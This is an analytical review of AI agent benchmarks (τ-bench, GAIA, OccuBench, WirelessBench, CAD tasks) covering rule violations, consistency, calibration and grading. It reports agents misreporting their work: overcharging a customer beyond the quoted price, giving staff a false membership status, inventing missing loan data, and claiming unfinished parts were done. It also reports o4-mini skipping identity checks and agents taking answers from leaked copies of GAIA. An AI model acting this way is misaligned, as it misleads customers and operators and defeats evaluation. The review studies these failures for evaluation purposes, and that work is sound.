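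If the version of the airline tasks that Cao and colleagues used has the same share of impossible requests, the do-nothing agent's pass^4 on them would be 0.38, which is higher than Kimi's or Mistral's before any gating.

### An upgrade at three times the quoted price

In one of Mistral's corrupt successes, a simulated customer named Omar Rossi has a one-way trip from Newark to Chicago. He wants to upgrade it from basic economy to economy, change the passenger from Ivan Garcia to himself, and add three checked bags.

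The agent finds the right booking among Rossi's four, and Rossi asks for the upgrade first. The agent estimates the new price at $200 without looking up the economy fares, subtracts $131 for the old ticket, and quotes a difference of $69. Rossi agrees to pay $69 from his gift card. The agent makes the change, but economy fares on the two flights come to $340, so the system charges his card $209. The agent then adds the bags, which are free for a Gold member, and changes the passenger. The attempt passes because the database now matches the expected one and the task doesn't require any specific text in the agent's replies.

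The correct final state includes the $209 charge, but the agent got the customer's consent for only a third of that amount. The policy requires the customer to confirm the actual charge. The expected database is therefore right only if the customer would have agreed to pay $209, and a real customer might have kept the cheaper ticket instead.

Cao and colleagues describe the case more harshly than the transcript supports. Because the customer had originally paid $161, they accuse the agent of inventing the $131 to make the upgrade look cheap. But the system evidently used the same figure, since $340 minus the $209 charge is $131. They also write that the customer left believing the upgrade had cost $69, although the agent reported the $209 charge immediately afterwards. The agent did make up the $200 estimate, and it charged three times the agreed amount, so the violation stands. But the researchers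 call the case "bait-and-switch", which implies intent, and the agent may only have guessed badly.

One of GPT-5's corrupt successes could harm the airline. A customer with a delayed flight claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation. The agent looks up her account, which lists her as "regular", but then transfers her to an employee with a note describing her as a Gold member. The database has not changed, so the attempt passes. An employee who trusted the note might pay her compensation she was not entitled to.

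### How far to trust the figures

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents. To see how often it raised false alarms, the researchers read all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed 124 of the flags, or about 95%. Of the 32 flagged conversations in which GPT-5 was the agent, two were false alarms.

The manual check did not cover the airline successes that GPT-5 had not flagged (about 165, based on the published rates), so nobody knows how many violations it missed. If GPT-5 judges its own conversations more leniently than those of the other models, its 27% is too low and its lead over Kimi and Mistral is exaggerated. Using a judge from another developer, or manually reading some unflagged conversations, would help settle this.

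The check did not cover retail either, and the two most striking results, the reversal of Mistral and Kimi and the fall in GPT-5's pass^4, are both from retail. The published rates imply nearly 500 flagged retail successes, and the evidence for these is weaker. The researchers verified a random sample of 150 of the judge's assessments and confirmed 134, or 89%. For two types of error, they also compared the agent's actions with the answer key. This supported the judge's assessment about 90% of the time, though the test depends on the answer keys being correct.

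The reversal would probably remain with errors on that scale. If 11% of the flagged retail successes were false alarms for both models, the gated success rate would rise to about 0.31 for Kimi and 0.22 for Mistral. Even if every Kimi flag were correct, about one in five Mistral flags would have to be wrong for the two rates to be equal.

Some corrupt successes were not successes at all. In one of Mistral's airline conversations, a simulated customer wants to move an outbound flight to 24 May and upgrade three passengers to business class, provided the extra cost stays under $1,000. The agent presents the fare for one passenger, $1,197, as the total for all three. The customer accepts and ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent never gets a turn to make the changes. The attempt passes because the answer key expects no changes.

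Cuadron and colleagues list what appears to be the same task among those with a wrong answer key. In their version, the correct result is that the flight is moved and the passengers stay in economy. By that standard the attempt failed, and a corrected benchmark would have marked it as a failure without any check of the conversation.

The same flaw in the simulated customer can also count against a good agent. In one conversation, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket, which the policy does not allow. GPT-5 refuses and eventually offers her a new booking that the policy permits. She accepts, but the conversation ends before the agent can book. The agent passed, but it would have failed if it had made the booking, because the answer key treats any change to the database as an error. The judge flagged the missing booking as a broken promise. It also flagged a real violation,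 since the agent had tried to transfer her to staff after she had refused a transfer. Cao and colleagues identify the ending as a fault of the benchmark and attribute four of Mistral's 14 execution errors to the same cause.

The manual reading confirmed many cases of corrupt success, so it is still not a minor problem. But the exact percentages come from three 2025 models and a benchmark with known faults. Newer models may do better, as Rabanser and colleagues found when they compared rule violations across model generations.

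### Which violations would an operator mind?

The gate sets a conversation's score to zero for any violation, however minor, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. In one flagged conversation, Kimi told a customer that basic economy cannot be changed, without mentioning that a cabin upgrade is possible. In another, Kimi said that an 11 p.m. flight departed at 5 p.m., which could have left the customer waiting at the airport for six hours.

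The counts for each kind of violation are more useful to an operator because they show which kinds of errors an agent tends to make. In the table below, the number of passed attempts is each model's success rate multiplied by its 200 attempts at the airline tasks. One conversation can contain several kinds of violation.

| Airline tasks | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed attempts | 120 | 96 | 80 |
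| Flagged as corrupt | 32 | 36 | 63 |
| Action against the policy | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| False statement about the policy | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| Mismatch between words and actions | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| False statement about data | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| Customer's wish or question ignored | 4 | 1 | 6 |

An airline might care most that its agent does not give customers wrong prices, times or flight details. If only false statements about data disqualified a success, the corrupt share would fall from 27% to about 2% for GPT-5, from 38% to about 8% for Kimi and from 78% to about 34% for Mistral. GPT-5 would then look almost harmless, but Mistral would still be unusable for most purposes. An airline more worried about unauthorised refunds and cancellations would look first at the policy row, where GPT-5 has its highest count.

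A judge that checks only a short list of serious rules will naturally find violations in fewer conversations than one that checks every rule. The judge behind Princeton HAL's leaderboard checks for only four kinds of violation, including unauthorised changes and wrong amounts. On the 26 sound airline tasks, it found no violation in 98% of the leading agent's conversations. This result is not directly comparable with that of Cao and colleagues, because the models and tasks also differ.

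*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) checks agents against a very long list of rules. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract every explicit rule from an agent's instructions, then makes further model calls to check a conversation against those rules. For one airline conversation, it extracted 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of its steps. The paper applies AgentPex to 424 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as agents. Of the 58 Claude conversations with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

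In 449 of the 723 violations reported for Claude, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. This could matter if the agent announced a result before the tool had returned it, or if the operator's software could not handle such messages. Otherwise a customer would hardly notice. The 83% sounds worse than most of Cao and colleagues' results, but it gives little idea of how often Claude did something an operator would object to, because Sharma and colleagues do not report how many of the 48 conversations would be free of violations without this rule.

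The paper's worked example has the same weakness. A customer with seven reservations asks the agent to find and cancel duplicates, and the agent cancels the right two. AgentPex deducts points for several messages that combine text with a tool call, and for a remark that the new itinerary "now makes more sense", which breaks a rule against subjective comments. It also flags that the agent did not look up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. Only the missing confirmation could hide a real failure, such as a cancellation that did not go through.

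Some rules are hard to classify without knowing which model is following them. The instructions require agents to use a calculator tool for arithmetic, and Claude skipped it 11 times. In one example, it correctly added $248 and $259 without the tool, and nobody was worse off. For an agent such as Mistral, which told a customer $282 instead of $542, the same rule might prevent serious errors.

The most worrying violation in the study occurred only seven times, when o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying who the customer was. The other two models never did this. Yet o4-mini had by far the best score for following the required order of steps, 80.6 out of 100 against 59.2 for Claude, partly because it never combined text with a tool call. It also had the highest overall score of the three, 62.9, just ahead of GPT-4.1. An operator who chose by overall score would pick the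 only agent that skipped identity checks, which many operators would want to be mandatory.

AgentPex gives some errors more weight than others, and it caps the overall score at the lowest score on any check it treats as critical. But the checks are broad categories such as "rules about messages", so an important rule can share a category with trivial ones. The tool can also penalise one mistake twice if it puts the same instruction in two categories. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers who get an alert for every stylistic slip will stop paying attention, and suggest that instructions separate mandatory rules from advice.

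Checking a conversation costs about two cents and takes nine model calls, so cost is not much of an obstacle. Checking the rules does not replace comparing databases, though, because some wrong changes to the database don't show up in the conversation. When the researchers used the score for messages alone to predict which conversations had failed the benchmark, a threshold of 65 caught only 48% of the failures. Comparing databases also misses some errors, such as a false price given in the conversation.

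## Agents with the same average score and different reliability

Suppose an operator tests two agents on a large set of tasks, and both pass 90% of their attempts. One of them, the erratic agent, has a 90% chance of passing whichever task it attempts. The other, the steady agent, passes nine tasks out of ten every time and fails the tenth every time. Their success rates are the same, but other measures tell them apart:

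| Measure | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The erratic agent has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of passing a given task eight times in a row. The steady agent's chance is still 90%, because it never fails a task it can do.

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task have the same result, pass or fail. If p is the agent's success rate on one task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. The agent's overall consistency is the average over all tasks. The erratic agent passes each task 90% of the time, so its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on every task, while the steady agent's is 1.

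An operator who can check results easily should prefer the erratic agent. If a coding task has good tests, the operator can rerun the agent whenever the tests fail. Two attempts are enough for 99% of the tasks and three for 99.9%. The steady agent would fail the same tasks again.

An airline that cannot check every conversation should usually prefer the steady agent. If that agent fails only on group bookings, the airline can discover this in testing and send those bookings to its staff. The erratic agent has no single type of request that the airline could send to staff, and it may later fail a request it handled correctly in testing. However, if the airline cannot work out which requests the steady agent fails, both agents will still fail one customer in ten. The steady agent will always fail customers with the same problem, and trying again will not help them.

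Outcome consistency is only useful alongside the success rate, since an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. Together, the two figures determine pass^2, which is the average of p² over the tasks:

pass^2 = success rate − (1 − outcome consistency) / 4

For the erratic agent this gives 0.90 − 0.36/4 = 0.81, which is 0.9². For longer series of attempts, the operator needs to know how p varies between tasks.

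### Repeated runs of 15 models

Real agents fall between these two extremes. To find out where, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, one of which was the airline half of τ-bench, limited to the 26 tasks left after the audit of its answer keys.

The other benchmark was GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The researchers used 165 of the questions. To answer one, an agent may have to search the web, read an attached file or write a short program. Each question has a short factual answer, and the grader requires an exact match apart from small differences in formatting. Level 1 questions take one or two steps, and Level 3 questions take six or more. People typically get more than 90% of the questions right.

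Agents could also find some of the GAIA answers without solving the questions. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' own site, agents had access to a folder containing the answers, and some went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked both before the final version of the study. They also found that every question with an Excel file had failed because of a missing software component. A bug like this makes an agent look more consistent, because the agent fails the same questions every time.

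Under the protocol, the researchers run every task five times. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. The runs still differ slightly, for example because the provider's servers process requests in different batches and round numbers differently.

Further runs used five versions of each task, which GPT-4o had rewritten to imitate the typos and abbreviations of hurried users. Other runs changed the format of the data, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", or made some tool calls fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the transcripts for broken rules.

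### How the metrics work

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, a division they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

**Consistency** is the average of three parts. The first is outcome consistency. The second compares the types of action the agent takes across runs and the order it takes them in. The third compares the time and money it uses, since an agent that costs fifty times more on some runs is hard to budget for.

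In the first version of the paper, the formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task with mixed results, even if the agent had passed four times out of five. Readers noticed the mistake, and the formula above is the corrected one. It still gives somewhat high scores when there are few runs. A task that an agent passes half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same result.

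**Robustness** compares accuracy under changed conditions with normal accuracy:

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1)

The researchers calculate robustness separately for rewritten prompts, changed data formats and tool faults. For example, Princeton's *Provider* page for Google gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a prompt robustness of 0.69 on GAIA. This means its accuracy on rewritten questions was 69% of its normal 46.7%, or about 32%.

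**Predictability** depends on the agent's stated confidence. Calibration measures whether the confidence is right on average. The researchers sort the attempts into groups by confidence and, in each group, compare the average confidence with the share of attempts that passed:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |share passed in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of attempts in group b, and N is the total number of attempts. If attempts with 90% confidence succeed only 55% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.35.

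Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. Every passed attempt is paired with every failed one, and the score is the share of pairs in which the passed attempt had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that passes 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which tasks it failed. An operator who wants to send doubtful cases to a person needs an agent with good discrimination.

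The overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, a third measure that reflects both properties. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

**Safety** here covers only broken rules and how much harm they could do. Compliance is the share of attempts in which the agent broke no rule. For each attempt with a violation, the worst one gets a weight w of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and

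harm severity score = 1 − average w over attempts with a violation

The overall safety score is calculated by multiplying the share of attempts with violations by the average weight of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke a rule in 14% of its τ-bench conversations, with an average weight of 0.73. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.14 × 0.73 = 0.90, which looks reassuring even though its violations are mostly serious. The weights are also debatable. The judge's instructions rate exposing personal data as "high" severity, but that rating converts to a weight of only 0.5.

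The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions. They reason that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average score.

### Which parts of reliability improved

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models break fewer rules and are better calibrated, but Rabanser and colleagues found much less progress in two other parts of reliability, consistency and discrimination. They suggest that developers may not be training for these yet.

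Still, current agents are more like the steady agent than the erratic one. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a similar accuracy, 59.0%, and a consistency of 0.73. The protocol specifies five runs per task, but these figures fit three, with GPT-5.2 passing 47 of 78 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash passing 46. If so, GPT-5.2 passed some runs and failed others on 6 of the 26 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 8. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each task on each run would have a consistency of about 0.36 over three runs.

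A difference of two tasks is too small to choose a model by. But mixed results on a quarter of the tasks are a serious problem for an airline, because customers with identical requests would get different answers.

Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones. On τ-bench, Google's smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.86 for outcome consistency and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.79, although their accuracy is nearly the same. Two tasks account for the difference in consistency. Researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

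Agents are also more consistent from run to run in the types of action they choose than in the order they take them. This matters to an operator who has to audit the agent's work, but not much to one who only needs a correct answer. The researchers accept that varied behaviour can be an advantage, for instance in brainstorming, and suggest leaving this kind of consistency out of the assessment where it does not matter.

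An agent can also complete a task after going off course. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a map of each app's screens to follow eleven models step by step through 169 tasks in phone apps. In 51% of the successful runs, the agent left the path to its goal or got caught in a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but was the worst at recovering from these errors. The recovery ranking may be unfair to it, since a strong agent that goes wrong only in difficult places has harder situations to recover from.

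### Better calibration without better warnings

The difference between calibration and discrimination is easy to see in the GAIA results that Princeton publishes for Google's models:

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
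| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash is much better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its confidence is a far worse indicator of which answers are wrong. Its calibration may have improved only because it gets more answers right. An agent with 79.2% accuracy that always reported 100% confidence would score 0.79 for calibration, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash. An overconfident agent's calibration score therefore rises with its accuracy even if its confidence becomes no better at indicating which answers are wrong, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy.

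The lower failure rate does not explain all the progress in calibration. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scores 0.73 for calibration, while Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists 0.89 for GPT-5.5. The distance from a perfect score fell by 60%, from 0.27 to 0.11, while the failure rate fell by about half. GPT-5.5 also scores higher on discrimination, at 0.72 against 0.57, though its score rests on only about 16 failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 is the only model in the study that is consistently underconfident on GAIA.

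Google's models are also an exception to the slow progress in consistency, as the table shows. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score no higher in overall reliability on GAIA than their predecessors, according to the tracker.

Wrong answer keys also distort these measures. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost all models.

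### Tool faults that agents notice and faults that they miss

Most models in the study handled broken tools well. GPT-5.2 scored a perfect 1.0 for fault robustness on τ-bench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.98 there and 0.99 on GAIA. Rewritten prompts caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where a small misunderstanding can lead the agent to run an entirely different web search.

Some of that trouble may come from the rewriting. In the paper's example, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewritten version names Paris directly, which makes the question easier. Other versions could drop a detail that the agent needs. The paper describes only one check, a filter that removes very short versions.

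*OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of how agents handle faults. It contains 382 professional tasks from 100 kinds of work, including emergency triage, customs processing and train dispatching. Most of this work has no public test systems, so a language model simulates the environment. The model receives a description of, say, a hospital department, with its rooms, patients and rules, and generates a plausible response each time the agent calls a tool.

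The researchers ran nine models without faults, then with visible faults, hidden faults, and a mix of the two. Visible faults are error messages, such as a timeout, after which the agent only has to retry. Hidden faults return data that look normal but are incomplete or out of date. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Model | No faults | Visible | Hidden | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
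| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 75.9 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 73.3 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 68.1 | 53.9 | 63.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 50.0 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Average of all nine | 67.5 | 62.6 | 53.4 | 54.4 |

All nine models did worse with hidden faults than with visible ones. (The paper also calls hidden faults harder than mixed ones, but the averages differ by one point and five of the nine models show the opposite.)

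The two studies mostly agree about visible faults. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appear in both, lost little or nothing when a tool returned an error message. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, 90% of the faults were of this kind (timeouts, server errors, rate limits or failed connections), and the other 10% were truncated, malformed or empty responses.

Their agents probably also met far fewer faults than those in OccuBench. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but in the published pseudocode the test software then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%. If the experiments worked this way, only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent. In OccuBench, two faults each lasted for two consecutive calls, and an average task takes about 16 calls, so roughly a quarter of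 the calls were affected. The number of faults affects how many tasks an agent completes. With mixed faults, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5% of the tasks when there was either no fault or one fault per task, but 60.2% when there were four.

One OccuBench task shows the danger of hidden faults. The agent has to check whether the income from a block of 15 flats is at least 1.20 times the loan payments. The tool returns records for only two flats, without an error message. Claude Opus 4.6 notices, requests the records again and receives all 15. It calculates a ratio of 1.19, so the property fails. Kimi K2.5 also tries again, but gets the same two records. It then assumes the other 13 flats are like these two, calculates a ratio of 1.72 and reports that the property passes.

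Kimi's failure was partly bad luck, because its second request came while the fault was still active. But it had enough information to detect that it had data on only two of 15 flats, and it could have sent a third request or reported that the data were incomplete. A lender would much prefer an agent that stops with an error message to one that approves the loan on invented figures, but the completion rate counts each as one failed task.

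OccuBench's percentages depend on which model simulates the environment. With Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, eight agents completed 67.9% of the tasks on average. With GPT-5.2, the same agents completed 29.3%, partly because GPT-5.2 broke the rules of the simulation. In one hospital task, it invented two empty rooms, and the agent failed because it put a patient in one of them. When Hu and colleagues used Qwen 3.5 Plus, the results were close to those with Gemini 3 Flash, and 24 of 28 pairs of agents ranked in the same order. The comparison between hidden and visible faults is more trustworthy than the percentages because it uses the same tasks and simulator throughout.

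### Whether better models will make these metrics unnecessary

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and an operator can plan around failures on a fixed set of tasks more easily than around random ones. Nobody would need to measure the consistency of an agent that passed every task on every attempt, and it could truthfully report 100% confidence each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but they argue against simply making models more capable and letting reliability follow. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, they reply, and evaluators keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

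A high average success rate limits how inconsistent an agent can be. An agent with an average success rate of P has an outcome consistency of at least (2P − 1)². This minimum is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so consistency scores distinguish less between agents with the same average as that average rises. But an agent with a consistency score near 1 can still fail over many repetitions. One that fails at random on 1% of attempts has only a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure.

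The reply is most convincing for robustness. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed similar shares of the OccuBench tasks without faults, 72.3% and 71.5%, but were nine points apart with hidden faults. An operator with unreliable data sources could not have predicted this gap from the fault-free scores. Greater capability would remove the gap only if it included checking whether data are complete, and such checks don't raise an agent's score on a benchmark whose tools always work.

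The study is a weak basis for ranking models, though. It covers only two benchmarks, and a model's results can differ greatly between them. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and another might retry failed calls or check incomplete data automatically. Setting the temperature to zero may make the agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. To learn how reliable their own agent is, operators will have to run it repeatedly on their own tasks, in the scaffold they intend to use, with the kinds of faulty data their systems produce.

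## Engineering answers judged by exact match and by tolerance

In engineering, an agent's answer is often a number, such as a data rate or the diameter of a hole. A grader that requires an exact match treats an error of a fraction of a percent the same as an error by a factor of a thousand. It is too harsh on answers that any engineer would accept, like the "96.12" that the CORE-Bench grader rejected, and too lenient on answers that could take down a network, which it counts as ordinary failures.

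Many engineering benchmarks therefore accept any answer within a tolerance, a maximum deviation from the reference answer. A badly chosen tolerance creates a new mismatch between the score and the agent's performance in use.

### Network management in WirelessBench

*WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 3,392 tasks in managing mobile networks. Textbook calculations make up 1,392 of them. In another 1,000, a new user asks in plain words for a service, such as browsing websites and checking email. The agent chooses between a part of the network built for large amounts of data and one built for fast, reliable responses. It then uses a tool to look up the signal quality at the user's location, assigns a share of the bandwidth and calculates the resulting data rate. In the last 1,000 tasks the user is moving, so the agent must first predict the user's next position. A prediction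 5 metres off can change the signal quality by two or three of its 15 levels, which makes the data rate wrong too.

A numerical answer gets full credit if it is within 1% of the reference, 0.9 if it is within 5%, 0.7 if it is within 10%, and zero otherwise. The grader first checks for a wrong unit or a wrong order of magnitude, which the researchers call catastrophic errors. Either one scores zero, even if the digits match. In radio engineering, for example, "30 dBm" means 1 watt and "30 dBW" means 1,000 watts.

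One of the textbook calculations asks for the capacity C of a channel with a bandwidth B of 50 MHz and a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0.1:

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR) = 50 × log₂(1.1) ≈ 6.875 Mbps

The answer key has 6.87 Mbps. For comparison, the researchers also scored the benchmark by exact match, which they define as an error of at most 0.1%. Some possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Error | Exact match | Tolerance-aware score |
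|---|---|---|---|
| 6.87 Mbps | none | 1 | 1 |
| 6.88 Mbps | 0.15% | 0 | 1 |
| 7.0 Mbps | 1.9% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 7.5 Mbps | 9.2% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 8.0 Mbps | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| 6.87 kbps | a thousand times too low | 0 | 0 (catastrophic) |

The second answer is the most accurate to three significant figures. The capacity is 6.8752 Mbps, which rounds to 6.88, but the answer key has it rounded down, so the second answer fails an exact match.

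The last two answers both score zero, although one is 16% too high and the other would leave the user with almost no connection. The catastrophic rule rarely changes the score, because most of the errors it covers are far above 10% and would score zero anyway. Its main use is to let evaluators count these errors separately. The rule compares exponents, so taken literally it would count 9.99 × 10⁻³ as catastrophic against a reference of 1.00 × 10⁻², although the two differ by only 0.1%.

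### What tolerance changed in the results

The tolerance helped some agents much more than others:

| Method | Exact match | Tolerance-aware | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 51.82 | 68.00 | 16.18 |
| ADAS | 52.07 | 62.32 | 10.25 |
| AFlow | 66.61 | 73.29 | 6.68 |
| The researchers' own agent | 79.05 | 84.64 | 5.59 |

(ADAS and AFlow are methods for designing agents automatically.)

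The researchers' agent checks its calculations by running code, so its answers tend to be either exact or clearly wrong. GPT-4o had no tools, and many of its answers were close but not exact. Exact match therefore exaggerates the difference between them, at 27 points compared with 17 under the tolerance. It also puts ADAS slightly ahead of GPT-4o, whereas the tolerance puts GPT-4o almost six points ahead. (The paper's own ranking places GPT-4o above ADAS under both rules, which contradicts its exact-match scores.)

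GPT-4o had to guess the signal quality, which only the tool provides, so part of the remaining 17-point gap does not reflect skill. Tong and colleagues also warn that they designed their agent and the benchmark together.

The paper reports that 23% of all errors were catastrophic mix-ups of units or magnitudes, but this figure comes only from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, used without tools. Wrong formulas accounted for 31% of that model's errors, breaks in the chain of reasoning for 28% and faulty arithmetic for 18%. The paper also says that agents with tools made almost no catastrophic errors, but it doesn't give a count.

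The share of errors that are large is also hard for an operator to use, because it can rise while large errors become rarer. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested newer models, without tools, on medical physics calculations such as calibrating the beam of a radiotherapy machine. The four best, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 99.3% and 100%, with nine wrong answers in 2,100 calculations. Four of the nine followed an official report on points where the benchmark departed from it or left something open. Of the five real errors, three made a radiation dose ten times too large or too small. These large errors occurred only once in 700 calculations, but they made up most of the real errors. A hospital would need to know both how often such errors occur and how large they are, which a score of 99.7% does not show.

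### Parts that agents wrongly report as finished

A wrong number is more dangerous when the agent presents it as correct. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) measures how often this happens in computer-aided design (CAD), using 13 tasks involving mechanical parts such as washers, brackets and stepped shafts. The agent writes a program, and a geometry engine builds the part from it and measures the result. The grader compares these measurements with the specification, using a published tolerance for each dimension. There are 122 checks in total, including checks on the number and depth of holes.

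A *silent failure* is an attempt that the agent reports as finished although the result is wrong. The researchers count only attempts that produced a valid solid, because anyone who runs a program that crashes will notice. They compared three set-ups:

- In the first, the agent writes the program once and never sees the part's measurements.
- In the second, it can revise the program, and it must see the measurements of its final version before it may report the part as finished. The measurements come without any verdict, so the agent has to compare them with the specification itself.
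- In the third, one copy of the model plans the part, another writes the program, and a third checks the measurements.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each attempted every task three times in each set-up, for a total of 156 attempts per set-up.

| Result | Written once | Measured first | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parts | 100 | 121 | 96 |
| Reported as finished | 153 | 126 | 89 |
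| Of these, correct | 98 (64%) | 121 (96%) | 85 (96%) |
| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |

Agents that wrote the program only once reported nearly every part as finished. In 33 of these cases there was no valid part, which is easy to detect. The 22 silent failures are harder to detect, so those parts could reach a workshop.

The separate checker was about as trustworthy as an agent that had to measure first, but it produced fewer correct parts and held back 11 of them. An operator would have little reason to prefer it on these tasks.

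To find out what had reduced the silent failures, the researchers repeated the second set-up with the same measurements but let agents report a part as finished before seeing them. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, and the share of parts reported as finished that were correct fell from 96% to 68%. The rise in silent failures could be chance (p = 0.056), and two of the four models had their reruns three months later. The fall in the share of correct parts is much too large to be chance.

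Agents also judged their own work badly when they had not measured it. Their average confidence was 97%, but only 64% of the parts were correct. With measurements, their confidence was much better calibrated, and for three of the four models it became a better guide to which parts were wrong. Qwen3.7-Max remained 100% confident whatever the result.

Measuring did not always help. DeepSeek designed a 30 mm bushing (a sleeve) whose hole should have run all the way through but stopped after 15 mm. The agent received the measurement and wrote that the hole was only half as long as required, but still reported the part as finished with 60% confidence.

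False reports of success are common outside engineering too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found them in 45% to 48% of failed conversations in the τ²-bench domains where only the agent can change things, and in 3% in the telecom domain, where the customer also takes actions. Language models used as judges were poor at detecting these false reports, partly because they relied on how confidently the agent had ended the conversation.

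### Wider and narrower tolerances

Rodrigues and colleagues regraded every part with all tolerances scaled up or down. The table shows the silent failures among the 156 attempts in each set-up.

| Tolerances | Written once | Measured first | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the published width | 33 | 17 | 14 |
| Half | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| As published | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Double | 20 | 5 | 4 |
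| Four times | 15 | 5 | 4 |

Most of the silent failures were gross errors, such as a missing recess or a hole in the wrong place, so moderate changes to the tolerances made little difference. The order of the set-ups never changed, but at the narrowest setting the rate of silent failures more than tripled for agents that measured first, so an operator who needs very precise parts could not rely on the 3.2%.

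Even a narrow tolerance also can't catch an error in a dimension that the grader doesn't check. An early version of the grader ignored hole depth, so it passed a plate whose holes went only 5 mm into 8 mm of material. When the researchers added this check and others that were missing, then regraded 519 stored attempts, 18 passes became failures. The regrade revealed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that collection.

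A tolerance also cannot resolve an ambiguous specification. In a blind review of 81 parts, a mechanical engineer on the research team disagreed with the grader about 14. Ten of these came from one task, whose description of an L-shaped bracket could mean a base either 40 mm or 48 mm deep. Without this task, the silent failure rate falls to 11.1% for agents that wrote the program once and 1.4% for those that measured first.

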